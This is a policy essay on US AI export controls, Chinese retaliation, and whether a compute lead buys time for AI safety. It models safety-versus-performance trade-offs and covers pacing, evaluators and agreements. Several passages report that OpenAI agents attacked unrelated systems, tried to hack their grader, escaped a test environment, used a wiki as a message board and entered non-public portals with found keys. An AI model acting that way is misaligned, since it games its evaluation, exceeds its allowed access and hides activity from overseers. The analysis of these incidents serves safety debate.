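To reduce the compute gap directly from 12x to 7x, mineral restrictions would have to deprive the United States of about two fifths of its computing power. A more realistic danger is that carmakers and defence companies run short of magnets and press Washington to give way. *From Industrial Policy to Coercion* argues that China's 2025 export cuts led to a truce over trade and technology, and that the United States had to negotiate to get its mineral supplies back.

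Such pressure is a bigger problem for slow controls. Suppose there is a one-in-five chance each year that Washington lifts a control to end Chinese retaliation. A ban on tool sales then has about a one-in-three chance of lasting the five years it needs to reduce the number of Chinese accelerators by a third. A rental ban has most of its effect within a year, and it has a four-in-five chance of lasting that long. When Washington lifts a rental ban, however, Chinese labs can rent again immediately, while a fab still has to order and install the machines it missed after a tool ban ends.

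Tool controls also expose more countries to retaliation. Capstone's *The US' Unprecedented Threat to Foreign Semiconductor Firms* warns that the MATCH Act could bring Chinese countermeasures against American allies. Earlier American rules on chipmaking tools were narrower, and the December 2024 rules exempted countries, such as the Netherlands and Japan, that could impose their own controls. Under the MATCH Act, the Dutch and Japanese governments would have to act against their own leading companies and might lose access to Chinese minerals.

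People close to the Chinese lithography industry expect it to produce competitive machines between 2028 and 2030, while most new rare-earth projects outside China will not reach full scale before about 2035. If both forecasts are right, China will be able to do without ASML's DUV machines several years before the West can do without Chinese magnets. Retaliation therefore moves tool controls down the ranking relative to the fast controls on accelerators and rental.

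Putting a control into law gives it some protection, because a president can trade away H200 licences or rental permits at a summit but needs Congress to repeal a statute. However, it also prevents him from offering to relax the control in return for something useful, such as a reliable supply of rare earths. Asia Society's *Rethinking the Small Yard, High Fence* describes export controls as having become a contest in which both sides use leverage, and the ability to make concessions is also valuable in such a contest.

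### Three competing packages

#### Restricting tools and selling chips

ITIF's *Overly Stringent Export Controls Chip Away at American AI Leadership* (spring 2025) argues for keeping the best chipmaking tools out of China while letting Nvidia sell chips to non-military customers there. ITIF says it is "much easier to control the fishing rod than the fish". The best tools come from a few companies in allied countries, and restricting those tools slows the whole Chinese chip industry. Chip sales pay for American research and take customers from Huawei. ITIF accepts that toolmakers will lose money and wants governments to help them find new markets in friendly countries.

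In the running example, this package is the worst of the three for Huawei. ITIF's main historical example is less convincing. ITIF says that export controls sped up Chinese progress because Huawei moved production of its Ascend 910 from TSMC to mainland China within about two years. But Huawei had to move because the United States had cut it off from TSMC. That restricted Huawei's ability to make chips, as the tool controls that ITIF supports would, rather than its ability to buy Nvidia's.

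The strongest objection to ITIF's package is that Chinese labs would get Nvidia's chips within months, while the tool controls would need years to reduce Chinese output. The Institute for Progress estimates that unrestricted sales of the H200 alone could narrow the gap in new computing power to 1.2 to one. The package makes sense if the lead matters mainly in the 2030s, but it is a poor choice for a government that might want to use its lead in the next two or three years.

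#### Restricting tools, chips and rental together

The three bills that congressional leaders want to attach to the defence package would combine most of these restrictions. The AI Overwatch Act would ban Blackwell sales, address remote access and give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips. Senator Elizabeth Warren supports all three. Several think tanks and advocacy groups want to add tool controls to existing chip limits. They include the Vandenberg Coalition, in *The MATCH Act* (2026), and the Foundation for American Innovation, in *The MATCH Act Is the Missing Piece* (2026). FDD Action's *Secure Line Readout* (2026) cites an indictment over more than $2.5 billion of diverted Nvidia servers as evidence that the present controls leave too many gaps.

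In a statement published by the Hudson Institute, David Feith notes that the White House had already adopted similar aims in its July 2025 AI Action Plan. The plan proposed denying adversaries advanced computing, tightening controls on tools and their components, and pressing allies not to take over the lost sales. The administration then allowed sales of the H20 and later the H200. Rhodium Group also puts Anthropic in this camp, because the company believes the United States can slow its own development only if China slows too.

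The best argument for the package is that leaving any channel open weakens the restrictions on the others. Opponents reply that the package gives Huawei a protected market and Beijing another reason to build a complete domestic industry. Rhodium's figures allow a rough test of this objection. The gap in 2030 would be 5x under strict enforcement if Chinese chip output grew fast, and also 5x under licensed rental if it grew slowly. So even if strict enforcement caused all of the faster growth, the United States would be no worse off in 2030 than under licensed rental, and it would have had a much larger lead in 2027.

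The objection is stronger for the years after 2030. With a large chip industry of its own, China would continue to catch up, and the leading state would have few controls left to slow it. Chinese retaliation and resentment among allies also make the package harder to maintain for long enough. Kyle Chan told a House committee in April 2026 that Chinese policymakers care less about reaching artificial general intelligence first than about efficient models, wide adoption and AI in physical machines. They chose these aims partly because computing power is scarce. Strict controls may therefore keep Chinese labs away from the frontier without making China less competitive in AI as a whole. A government that mainly fears the most capable systems could accept that result.

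#### Governing cloud and model access

Chatham House doubts that controlling hardware can preserve a lead, because smuggling is too profitable and better algorithms let developers do more with fewer chips. It proposes limiting the computing power available for training powerful models, checking who uses frontier systems through the cloud, and restricting what users may ask a model and how many questions they may ask. Evading all three measures should be harder than evading one. Rhodium's first scenario includes a simpler version of the cloud checks, in which large American companies supervise Chinese customers.

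Of the three packages, only supervised access lets the leading state tighten controls when it wants to slow down and relax them afterwards. But the claim about evading several layers at once applies only to someone who needs all of them. A Chinese lab that trains its own model on Huawei chips needs neither an American cloud nor an American model. Because labs can also use bought, smuggled or domestic chips, governing rented computing works only while those other sources remain limited. Access controls therefore depend on the hardware restrictions that Chatham House considers outdated.

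Open-weight models are the strongest objection to this approach. Graylin and Rosenwasser report that Chinese open-weight models handled less than 2 percent of the traffic on OpenRouter, a service that connects customers to many models, in late 2024. By 2026 they accounted for about 61 percent of usage among the top models. Many large companies buy directly from American labs, so this figure probably overstates the Chinese share of the whole market. But limits on questions to American models don't affect a customer who has downloaded a Chinese one. Bresnick (2026), in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models*, points out that American chips and cloud services help these models spread. A Malaysian company can run Kimi K3 on Nvidia accelerators for its own customers, and the November rule does not restrict this unless the company supplies computing to a Chinese company.

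## When a lead makes AI development safer

A longer lead does not make AI safer by itself. People who support export controls for safety reasons rely on an argument with four steps:

1. Controls widen the leading state's lead.
2. A wider lead lets its developers slow down without losing first place.
3. The developers do slow down.
4. The time they gain reduces the risk of a disaster.

The argument works only if all four steps hold. Someone who gives each step a 70 percent chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, should give the whole argument a 24 percent chance. Controls on accelerators and rental can probably widen the lead for at least a few years, so most of the doubt concerns the other three steps.

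### Amodei's case for slowing down

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, a company that would gain from some of his proposals, gives two reasons to slow down. The first is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do more and more of the work of building their successors. He says this has made progress drastically faster since about the summer of 2026 and could outrun people's ability to control the results. The second is an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked systems unrelated to their task, including Hugging Face's, and tried to hack the grader evaluating them. The damage was small, but he fears that within six to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the entire internet.

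He calls his remedy "pacing" and distinguishes it from a halt. Companies would take enough time to align each model (make it reliably do what people intend), and outside evaluators would confirm that they had done so. He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too simple for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous ones. Today's models are advanced enough for that, and he believes that "an extra year or two" before AI reaches critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk.

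Amodei supports export controls because of China. He argues that democracies can slow down only by the size of their lead over projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party, according to the summary of his essay in *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026). Amodei fears that those projects would take the risks American companies are trying to prevent and that, if nothing went wrong, China could dominate democracies militarily. He therefore asked Washington to keep powerful chips and chipmaking equipment out of China and to crack down on smuggling and remote access, according to *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026).

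Anthropic had supported such controls for some time. In an interview with ChinaTalk after DeepSeek's success in early 2025, Amodei argued that if the two countries were evenly matched, nothing would stop either from pressing ahead with AI development. That December, Chhabra (2025) told a Senate committee on Anthropic's behalf that, of the factors governments could control, access to chips and chipmaking tools had the most effect on the gap.

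### How much time a lead buys

The American lead of about eight months is shorter than the extra year or two that Amodei wants. In the formula T = L / (r − v), the leader works at a fraction v of its normal pace for T months before the rival catches up. This delays the leader's progress by (1 − v)T months in total. If the rival moves at the leader's normal pace (r = 1), the delay always equals L, so an eight-month lead allows eight months of delay however the leader spreads them out. The delay can be longer only if the rival is slower. The table assumes that the leader works at half speed.

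| Rival's pace, compared with the leader's normal pace | Months until the rival draws level | Total delay to the leader's progress |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 16 | 8 months |
| 83% | 24 | 12 months |
| 67% | 48 | 24 months |

Controls would therefore have to slow Chinese labs by a sixth to a third to give Amodei the time he wants, unless the lead grows first.

Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, thinks the United States could pace AI development much more than this. By pacing he means limiting the computing that labs spend on research while they continue to sell their existing models. He puts the American advantage in computing at nine to one and estimates that a leading American lab has 3.5 times as much as a Chinese one. Doubling the number of chips does not double the speed of research, so he estimates that the American lab's research is about 1.9 times as fast.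 It could then match the Chinese lab's speed with less than a third of its computing. In the formula, r would be 0.53, and American labs could work at just over half speed indefinitely without losing their lead.

The record since 2023 does not fit this estimate well. The American lead has stayed at about seven or eight months, so Chinese labs have advanced about as fast as American ones with much less computing power. Some of that speed comes from copying, and Parrack accepts that the American lead is illusory if China can erase it overnight by distilling models or stealing weights. He sees this as another reason for pacing, because labs need time to protect themselves against foreign spies.

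A follower that copies the leader also slows down when the leader does. Suppose half of a Chinese lab's pace comes from copying American work, and that half slows in step with the American labs. If American labs work at half speed, the Chinese lab's pace falls to 75 percent. It then needs 32 months to close an eight-month lead, and American labs gain 16 months of delay instead of eight. Nobody knows the real share, but most estimates of how long a lead lasts leave out this effect and so are probably too short.

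Beijing may also care more about wide adoption than about reaching the frontier first, as Kyle Chan told Congress. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* describes Beijing as willing to accept a lag of one or two years. If that is right, American labs have more room to slow down than an eight-month gap suggests.

Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, doubts that any lead in AI can last, because software spreads too quickly. He notes that the performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from nine to two percent in 13 months. Percentages make such gaps look smaller than they are, but his main point is that a country that drops safety rules to get ahead gives up permanent protection for a lead of a few months. This is also a problem for the argument that a lead improves safety if governments win support for controls by describing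 AI as a race, because that description makes safety rules look like a handicap.

A very large lead can also be dangerous. Bauschard cites a 2025 FP Analytics report warning that Beijing might act against Taiwan or attack American AI projects if it believed American companies were close to artificial general intelligence. The same lead that gives American researchers time could convince Chinese leaders that they must act soon or lose the chance. A war over Taiwan would also cut off the United States' supply of accelerators.

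### Would American developers slow down?

The beliefs that persuade governments to impose controls may also stop them from using the lead for safety. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* describes a common view among American policymakers that the first country to reach something like artificial general intelligence wins. Someone who believes this has good reason to restrict China's access to chips, but none to let American labs slow down afterwards. The day after Amodei's essay appeared, President Trump played down calls for a slowdown and said that "whoever wins AI, wins", according to ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026).

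The companies have commercial reasons to keep going. Anthropic went public on 19 November, raising more than $81 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public*). The day before, the Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which now has over 1,000 signatories, who accuse Anthropic of warning about recursive self-improvement while racing to achieve it first, and of having "quietly weakened its safety pledges". According to The Next Web, the organisers were referring in part to Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to drop its unilateral commitments to pause.

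The statement shows that many informed people do not trust Anthropic, but it does not measure how carefully the company works. The signatories also disagree with one another, since they include both safety researchers and people who want AI to advance faster. Jacob Coxon, who spent three years training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, has more direct knowledge. *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About* (Mok, 2026) reports that when he resigned from Anthropic in September, he wrote that neither company was acting responsibly.

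Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published in November, acknowledges a "real tension" in Anthropic's strategy. The company wants to set an example that its competitors have to follow, which works best if it leads, but staying in the lead speeds up the whole field. He says Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its commercial lead for its mission. Betz's *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* (2026) reported on 7 December that Amodei would support a pause only as part of a verifiable global freeze that included China. This is consistent with his essays, because a pause would go further than pacing. But it means he does not think an American lead, however useful, is enough to justify a complete stop.

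There is better evidence that companies stop when something goes wrong. Parrack notes that OpenAI had to interrupt its work after its agents escaped from their test environment, and that it cancelled a release in September over safety concerns. He estimates that failed training runs, forced pauses and the cancelled release delayed the company by weeks to months. OpenAI accepted these delays during a close race with Anthropic, so it did not need a comfortable lead to stop. Parrack adds that a steady pace might be no slower than rushing if it avoids such setbacks. In that case, labs could be careful without a lead, and the safety case for export controls would be much weaker.

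Many employees of the leading labs are less confident that anyone will slow down alone. They signed a statement, summarised by The AI Daily Brief, saying that competition prevents any single company or country from doing so. They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical tools and rules needed for a deliberate slowdown. If they are right, a lead makes the third step possible, but it will happen only through an agreement or a law.

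### What the extra time could achieve

Researchers can now study real failures of AI agents, which supports Amodei's claim that extra time would be worth more now than in 2023. Parrack lists several from the summer of 2026, all involving OpenAI's agents. They used a German software wiki as a message board, extracted census data with access keys they had found online, and entered a non-public portal for Australian Medicare statistics. OpenAI has since notified more than 100 organisations of such activity.

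But these agents already exist, so delaying the next generation does not remove the danger they pose. Labs also have to spend the time on safety. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) doubts that they would do enough. He thinks Amodei has to assume that careful work and moderate caution can reduce the risk to an acceptable level, and he calls even Anthropic's standards "woefully inadequate". Eight months could help a great deal if alignment mainly requires more testing and better procedures, but might change nothing if it requires a scientific breakthrough.

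Governments could use the time too. In *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, Leicht and Singer (2026) observe that most institutions cannot keep up with AI. A legislature that takes a year to pass a safety law gains little from an eight-month delay unless it has already started work on the law.

A leader that uses up its whole lead ends up level with its rival and under more pressure than before. The time is well spent only if the results last, as better alignment methods or a new law would. Extra testing of a single model would not help much with its successors.

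### How computing prices affect safety

Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, use a mathematical model to study how the price of computing affects the care that competing developers take. Each developer buys computing and divides it between performance and safety:

performance: p = B · X_p^β

safety: s = A · X_s^α · p^(−θ)

X_p and X_s are the amounts of computing power used for each purpose. B and A measure how productively the developer uses them, while β and α measure how quickly the results improve as the amounts grow. The last factor in the second formula is the "safety tax". If θ is positive, a more capable system is harder to make safe. s is the odds that the developer does not cause a disaster, so s = 4 means a 4 in 5 chance that it does not.

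A developer's chance of winning the race is its share of the total performance of all developers. The winner gets a prize worth 1, but only if no disaster happens. A disaster harms everyone by an amount d. In the basic version any developer can cause a disaster, and in a second version only the winner can.

If a developer doubles its computing for both purposes, s changes by a factor of

2^(α − θβ).

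When α and β are both 0.5, this factor is 0.84 for θ = 1.5 and 1.19 for θ = 0.5. If s starts at 4, a developer's chance of avoiding a disaster falls from 80 to 77 percent in the first case and rises to 83 percent in the second. More computing power makes developers less safe if performance grows faster than their ability to control it.

The same reasoning in reverse gives the paper's first result. When all developers are identical, more expensive computing makes them safer if θ is greater than α/β and less safe if it is smaller. If safety work gains less from extra computing than performance does, for example when α is 0.3 and β is 0.5, θ only has to exceed 0.6 for the higher price to make them safer.

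Nobody has good estimates of these numbers for current systems. Jensen and colleagues cite a 2022 study in which language models became more helpful and more harmless at similar rates as they grew. Those models mostly answered questions, while the incidents of 2026 involved agents that acted on their own and caused trouble partly because they were so capable. Amodei's fear that progress will outrun control amounts to a belief that θ is high or that α is low compared with β. If he is right, making computing more expensive for everyone would make AI safer, but export bans make it more expensive only for some developers. The worldwide memory shortage comes closer to doing this for everyone, because it raises costs in America as well as China.

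The model's equations are too complex to solve exactly, so Jensen and colleagues had a computer adjust each developer's choices until no developer could do better by changing its own. They checked their claims at many combinations of values but did not prove them. The model also assumes that developers choose only once and cannot enter or leave the race.

### Why a small advantage can do harm

A developer's expected prize is its chance of winning multiplied by the chance that no disaster happens. The developer therefore compares the percentage by which extra performance would raise its chance of winning with the percentage by which extra safety would raise the chance of avoiding disaster. Under the model's rule for who wins, a 1 percent improvement in performance raises a developer's chance of winning, q, by (1 − q) percent.

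| Chance of winning, leader and rival | Leader's gain from 1% better performance | Rival's gain from 1% better performance |
|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | 0.50% | 0.50% |
| 60% and 40% | 0.40% | 0.60% |
| 90% and 10% | 0.10% | 0.90% |
| 99% and 1% | 0.01% | 0.99% |

A small advantage makes the leader slightly more relaxed and the rival slightly more desperate, and these effects largely cancel out. If the advantage comes from cheaper computing, the leader also buys more of it, which makes the leader less safe when θ is high. With a very large advantage, the leader gains almost nothing from better performance and can spend on safety instead. The rival is still desperate, but it has so little computing that its systems are weak, and weak systems are easier to make safe when θ is positive. The rival also has some reason to avoid a disaster if it would suffer from one.

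Jensen and colleagues find that a large enough discount for one developer can bring the chance of a safe outcome as close to certainty as one likes, although a smaller discount may reduce that chance. This result assumes a prize of fixed size. If developers want powerful AI as soon as possible even without competition, the leader has a reason to keep moving quickly after the rival has fallen far behind. The most enthusiastic accounts of what AI could do for medicine or economic growth suggest that many developers do want it that soon.

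The paper studies discounts, so applying its results to export bans is an inference. A ban raises the rival's price instead of directly lowering the leader's. The rival then buys less computing, which makes it safer if θ is high, but it also falls behind and so has a reason to cut corners on safety. A ban can also give the leader a discount, as the limits on Chinese rentals may have done in November. In the model, a modest discount for developers who are already ahead can reduce safety.

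Even strict export controls would probably not create a very large advantage in this sense. If β is 0.5 and both sides use their computing in the same way, 12 times as much computing gives 3.5 times the performance and a 78 percent chance of winning. A 90 percent chance would require 81 times as much computing, and a 99 percent chance nearly 10,000 times as much. These requirements are lower if performance responds more strongly to computing, but the projected gaps are still larger than the small advantage that may do harm and smaller than the overwhelming one that clearly helps.

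### Who counts as safety-conscious

In the model, whether a government should favour the most careful developer depends on what "careful" means and on who can cause a disaster.

A developer may be careful because it believes that safety is hard to achieve. In the version where only the winner can cause a disaster, helping such a developer is better than giving its rival the same help if the rival is very complacent. If the developer is only somewhat more careful than its rival, helping it can do more harm than helping the rival. In the version where anyone can cause a disaster, even a large difference in beliefs does not guarantee that helping the careful developer is better. This version fits 2026 better, because OpenAI's agents broke into other organisations' systems before anyone had won the race.

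A developer may also be careful because it thinks a disaster would be very harmful. In many such cases, helping its less careful rival is safer. Helping the careful developer leads the careless one to cut corners to keep up, and the careful one may not be able to make up for this. If the careless developer gets the help instead, it is under less pressure, and its careful rival won't sacrifice much safety to catch up. Jensen and colleagues add that none of this applies to a developer that cares only about safety and not about winning.

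Amodei's argument treats American developers as careful and Chinese projects as careless, but there is little evidence for such a large difference. The most serious publicly known incidents of 2026 happened at an American company. Amodei warns against dismissing them as one company's failure, because similar but less severe incidents happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. Chinese labs may have had unreported incidents, and their weaker AI systems have fewer opportunities to cause trouble. Still, it would be hard to show that American and Chinese developers, or Anthropic and OpenAI, differ in carefulness by as much as the model requires.

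### Why export controls cannot choose between companies

Export controls can keep AI accelerators from reaching China, but they cannot direct them to the most careful American lab. They give every American developer the same protection from Chinese competition, whether or not it takes precautions. A company that spends nothing on safety may even gain more, because it can use all of its computing to take customers from the others.

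In the model, a national lead also does little to reduce the pressure on each American company. In the earlier example, four equal American labs compete with one Chinese lab, and strict enforcement gives each American lab six times as much computing as the Chinese lab. The table gives the percentage by which a 1 percent improvement in performance raises the chance of winning, with β at 0.5. The last column treats the four American labs as a team that sets its pace jointly.

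| Situation | American labs compete | American labs set their pace together |
|---|---|---|
| All five labs have equal computing | 0.80% | 0.20% |
| Each American lab has six times as much as the Chinese lab | 0.77% | 0.09% |
| The Chinese lab drops out | 0.75% | 0% |

While the American labs compete, export controls hardly affect their incentive to rush, because each lab still has three strong rivals at home. An agreement among the labs reduces that incentive from 0.80 to 0.20 percent even with no lead over China, and a lead then cuts the remainder by more than half. So export controls improve safety far more when an agreement is already in place, and an agreement helps even without them. The exact figures depend on a very simple model, but the columns differ so much that the conclusion probably doesn't depend on it.

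Anthropic published two scenarios for 2028 that show how broadly companies can define a lead. In the better one, democracies have a commanding lead in model intelligence, adoption and global distribution, thanks to tighter limits on chips and distillation. Wide adoption and distribution help American companies, but they do not give safety researchers more time.

### Tools that distinguish between developers

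#### Conditions on computing

Jensen and colleagues suggest future research on contracts that give a developer cheaper computing in return for a commitment to safety. Suppose a lab buys 100 units of computing and uses five for safety. A 20 percent discount lets it buy 125 units for the same money. If the discount requires the lab to use 30 units for safety, it still has 95 for performance. Safety work gets six times as much computing, which multiplies s by about 2.4 when α is 0.5. If the lab gets the discount with no conditions and still uses 5 percent of its computing for safety, s falls by about 5 percent when θ is 1.5.

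Cloud companies already give discounts to AI developers, and governments could offer subsidies or use of their own computing on the condition that developers do safety research. Checking compliance is harder, because the same chips serve both safety research and product development, and a lab could count ordinary product testing as safety research. The United States could also attach conditions to chip exports. The January 2026 rule on H200 sales already requires buyers to screen their customers, and a licence could require safety tests as well. Unlike a ban, that would at least distinguish between Chinese labs that run the tests and those that don't.

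#### Outside evaluators

Someone has to check how a lab uses its time and computing power. Amodei's plan starts by giving evaluators from organisations such as METR, which tests AI models, the same access as employees. Anthropic committed to this in September and has since started. Amodei says the White House Accord on Super Intelligence recommends similar steps for the whole industry.

Amodei compares the evaluators to the government supervisors who work inside some banks. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, replies that those supervisors have influence only because the law puts them there and the government can impose large fines. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. Evaluators who earn a fifth of that will want jobs at the company they are checking, while those who earn as much will probably depend on its funders. Karpf compares such evaluators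 to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before the energy company collapsed. He also quotes another critic, SE Gyges, who says METR has too few staff and only as much authority as Anthropic chooses to give it.

These objections are strong against voluntary evaluation but much weaker against evaluation required by law. In November Amodei proposed laws that would require embedded evaluators, risk assessments and independent audits. A public body could pay the evaluators from a fee on all developers, which would solve the problem Karpf describes without ending the evaluators' access. In an earlier model that Jensen and colleagues cite, publishing what each developer can do usually reduces risk, except in a fierce race where cutting corners almost guarantees victory.

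Liability distinguishes between companies after harm occurs. Mowshowitz quotes Amodei as saying that developers should pay for the harm they cause when they fail to take reasonable care, even if they have complied with AI laws. A careful lab would then pay less than a careless one, which no export control can achieve. Mowshowitz agrees but thinks liability is not enough on its own. A company cannot pay damages that exceed its own worth, so it has too little reason to prevent a disaster that large.

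#### Agreed limits on pace

A limit on pace binds all the developers who accept it, so a careful one can slow down without falling behind the others. Amodei's proposed law includes a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement. He admits that some agreements between competitors are legally difficult and need government support. According to The Next Web, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed on 30 November that labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. Labs would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit.

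Such limits require a measure that everyone accepts. OpenAI suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and that labs could easily game it. A limit on the computing used for research, as Parrack suggests, would be easier to check but would become less strict as researchers found more efficient methods. Either kind of limit could also protect the leading companies if it stopped smaller ones from catching up.

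### Do controls help or hinder an agreement with China?

Chinese officials have attacked the combination of cooperation and controls. Foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global governance of AI, according to ABC News. The Global Times called Amodei's essay a "Cold War playbook". The commerce ministry described it as further proof that the United States wants "technological hegemony", according to Stan. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University noted that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models.

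Some of this is routine diplomatic language, and Beijing would oppose export controls whatever Americans said about safety. Lizzi Lee, an analyst at the Asia Society, asked a more concrete question: if the United States wants China to cooperate on frontier safety while limiting its access to computing, "what exactly does that cooperation look like?"

Limited cooperation has proved possible despite the chip ban. Trump and Xi Jinping met in late September, and Amodei notes that the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. But a hotline doesn't require either country to slow its AI development, so we can't infer much from it about whether Beijing would agree to slow down.

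China would find an agreement on pace much harder to accept if it preserved the gap. If both countries halved their speed while China was eight months behind, China would need 16 months to reach today's American level. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that Beijing will not agree to stay in second place permanently. He wants Washington to use "the threat of throttling" to get a deal that binds both countries.

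A ceiling on capability could solve part of this problem. American labs would stop at an agreed level, and Chinese labs could continue until they reached it, after about eight months at their usual pace. Both would then need to show adequate safeguards before going further. The United States would trade its lead in the most capable systems for a slowdown that both countries could check, instead of leaving American labs to use the extra time alone.

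In an earlier model by Stafford and Trager, which Jensen and colleagues summarise, if two competitors are not too close, the leader has a reason to share some of its technology with the other if the other leaves the race in return. A wide lead may therefore make a deal easier, and the United States could offer licences for chips or computing. China is unlikely to withdraw altogether, but it might accept limits on the largest training runs in exchange for more computing for other uses.

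This works only if Washington can relax its controls. Amodei supports the three chip bills that Congress may attach to the defence package, according to Mowshowitz. But the AI Overwatch Act would keep the president from offering Blackwell chips in a deal for at least 18 months. A statute could avoid this by allowing sales under a verified agreement on safety, which would also give Beijing a reason to negotiate.

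Controls also affect how easily inspectors could verify an agreement. If China depends on American chips, mostly in known data centres, the two governments can count the chips and measure their use. Smuggled chips are harder to find, and a complete Chinese chip industry would produce accelerators that no American tracking system covers. Strict controls give the United States more to offer in negotiations over the next few years, but the longer they last without an agreement, the harder it may become to verify one.
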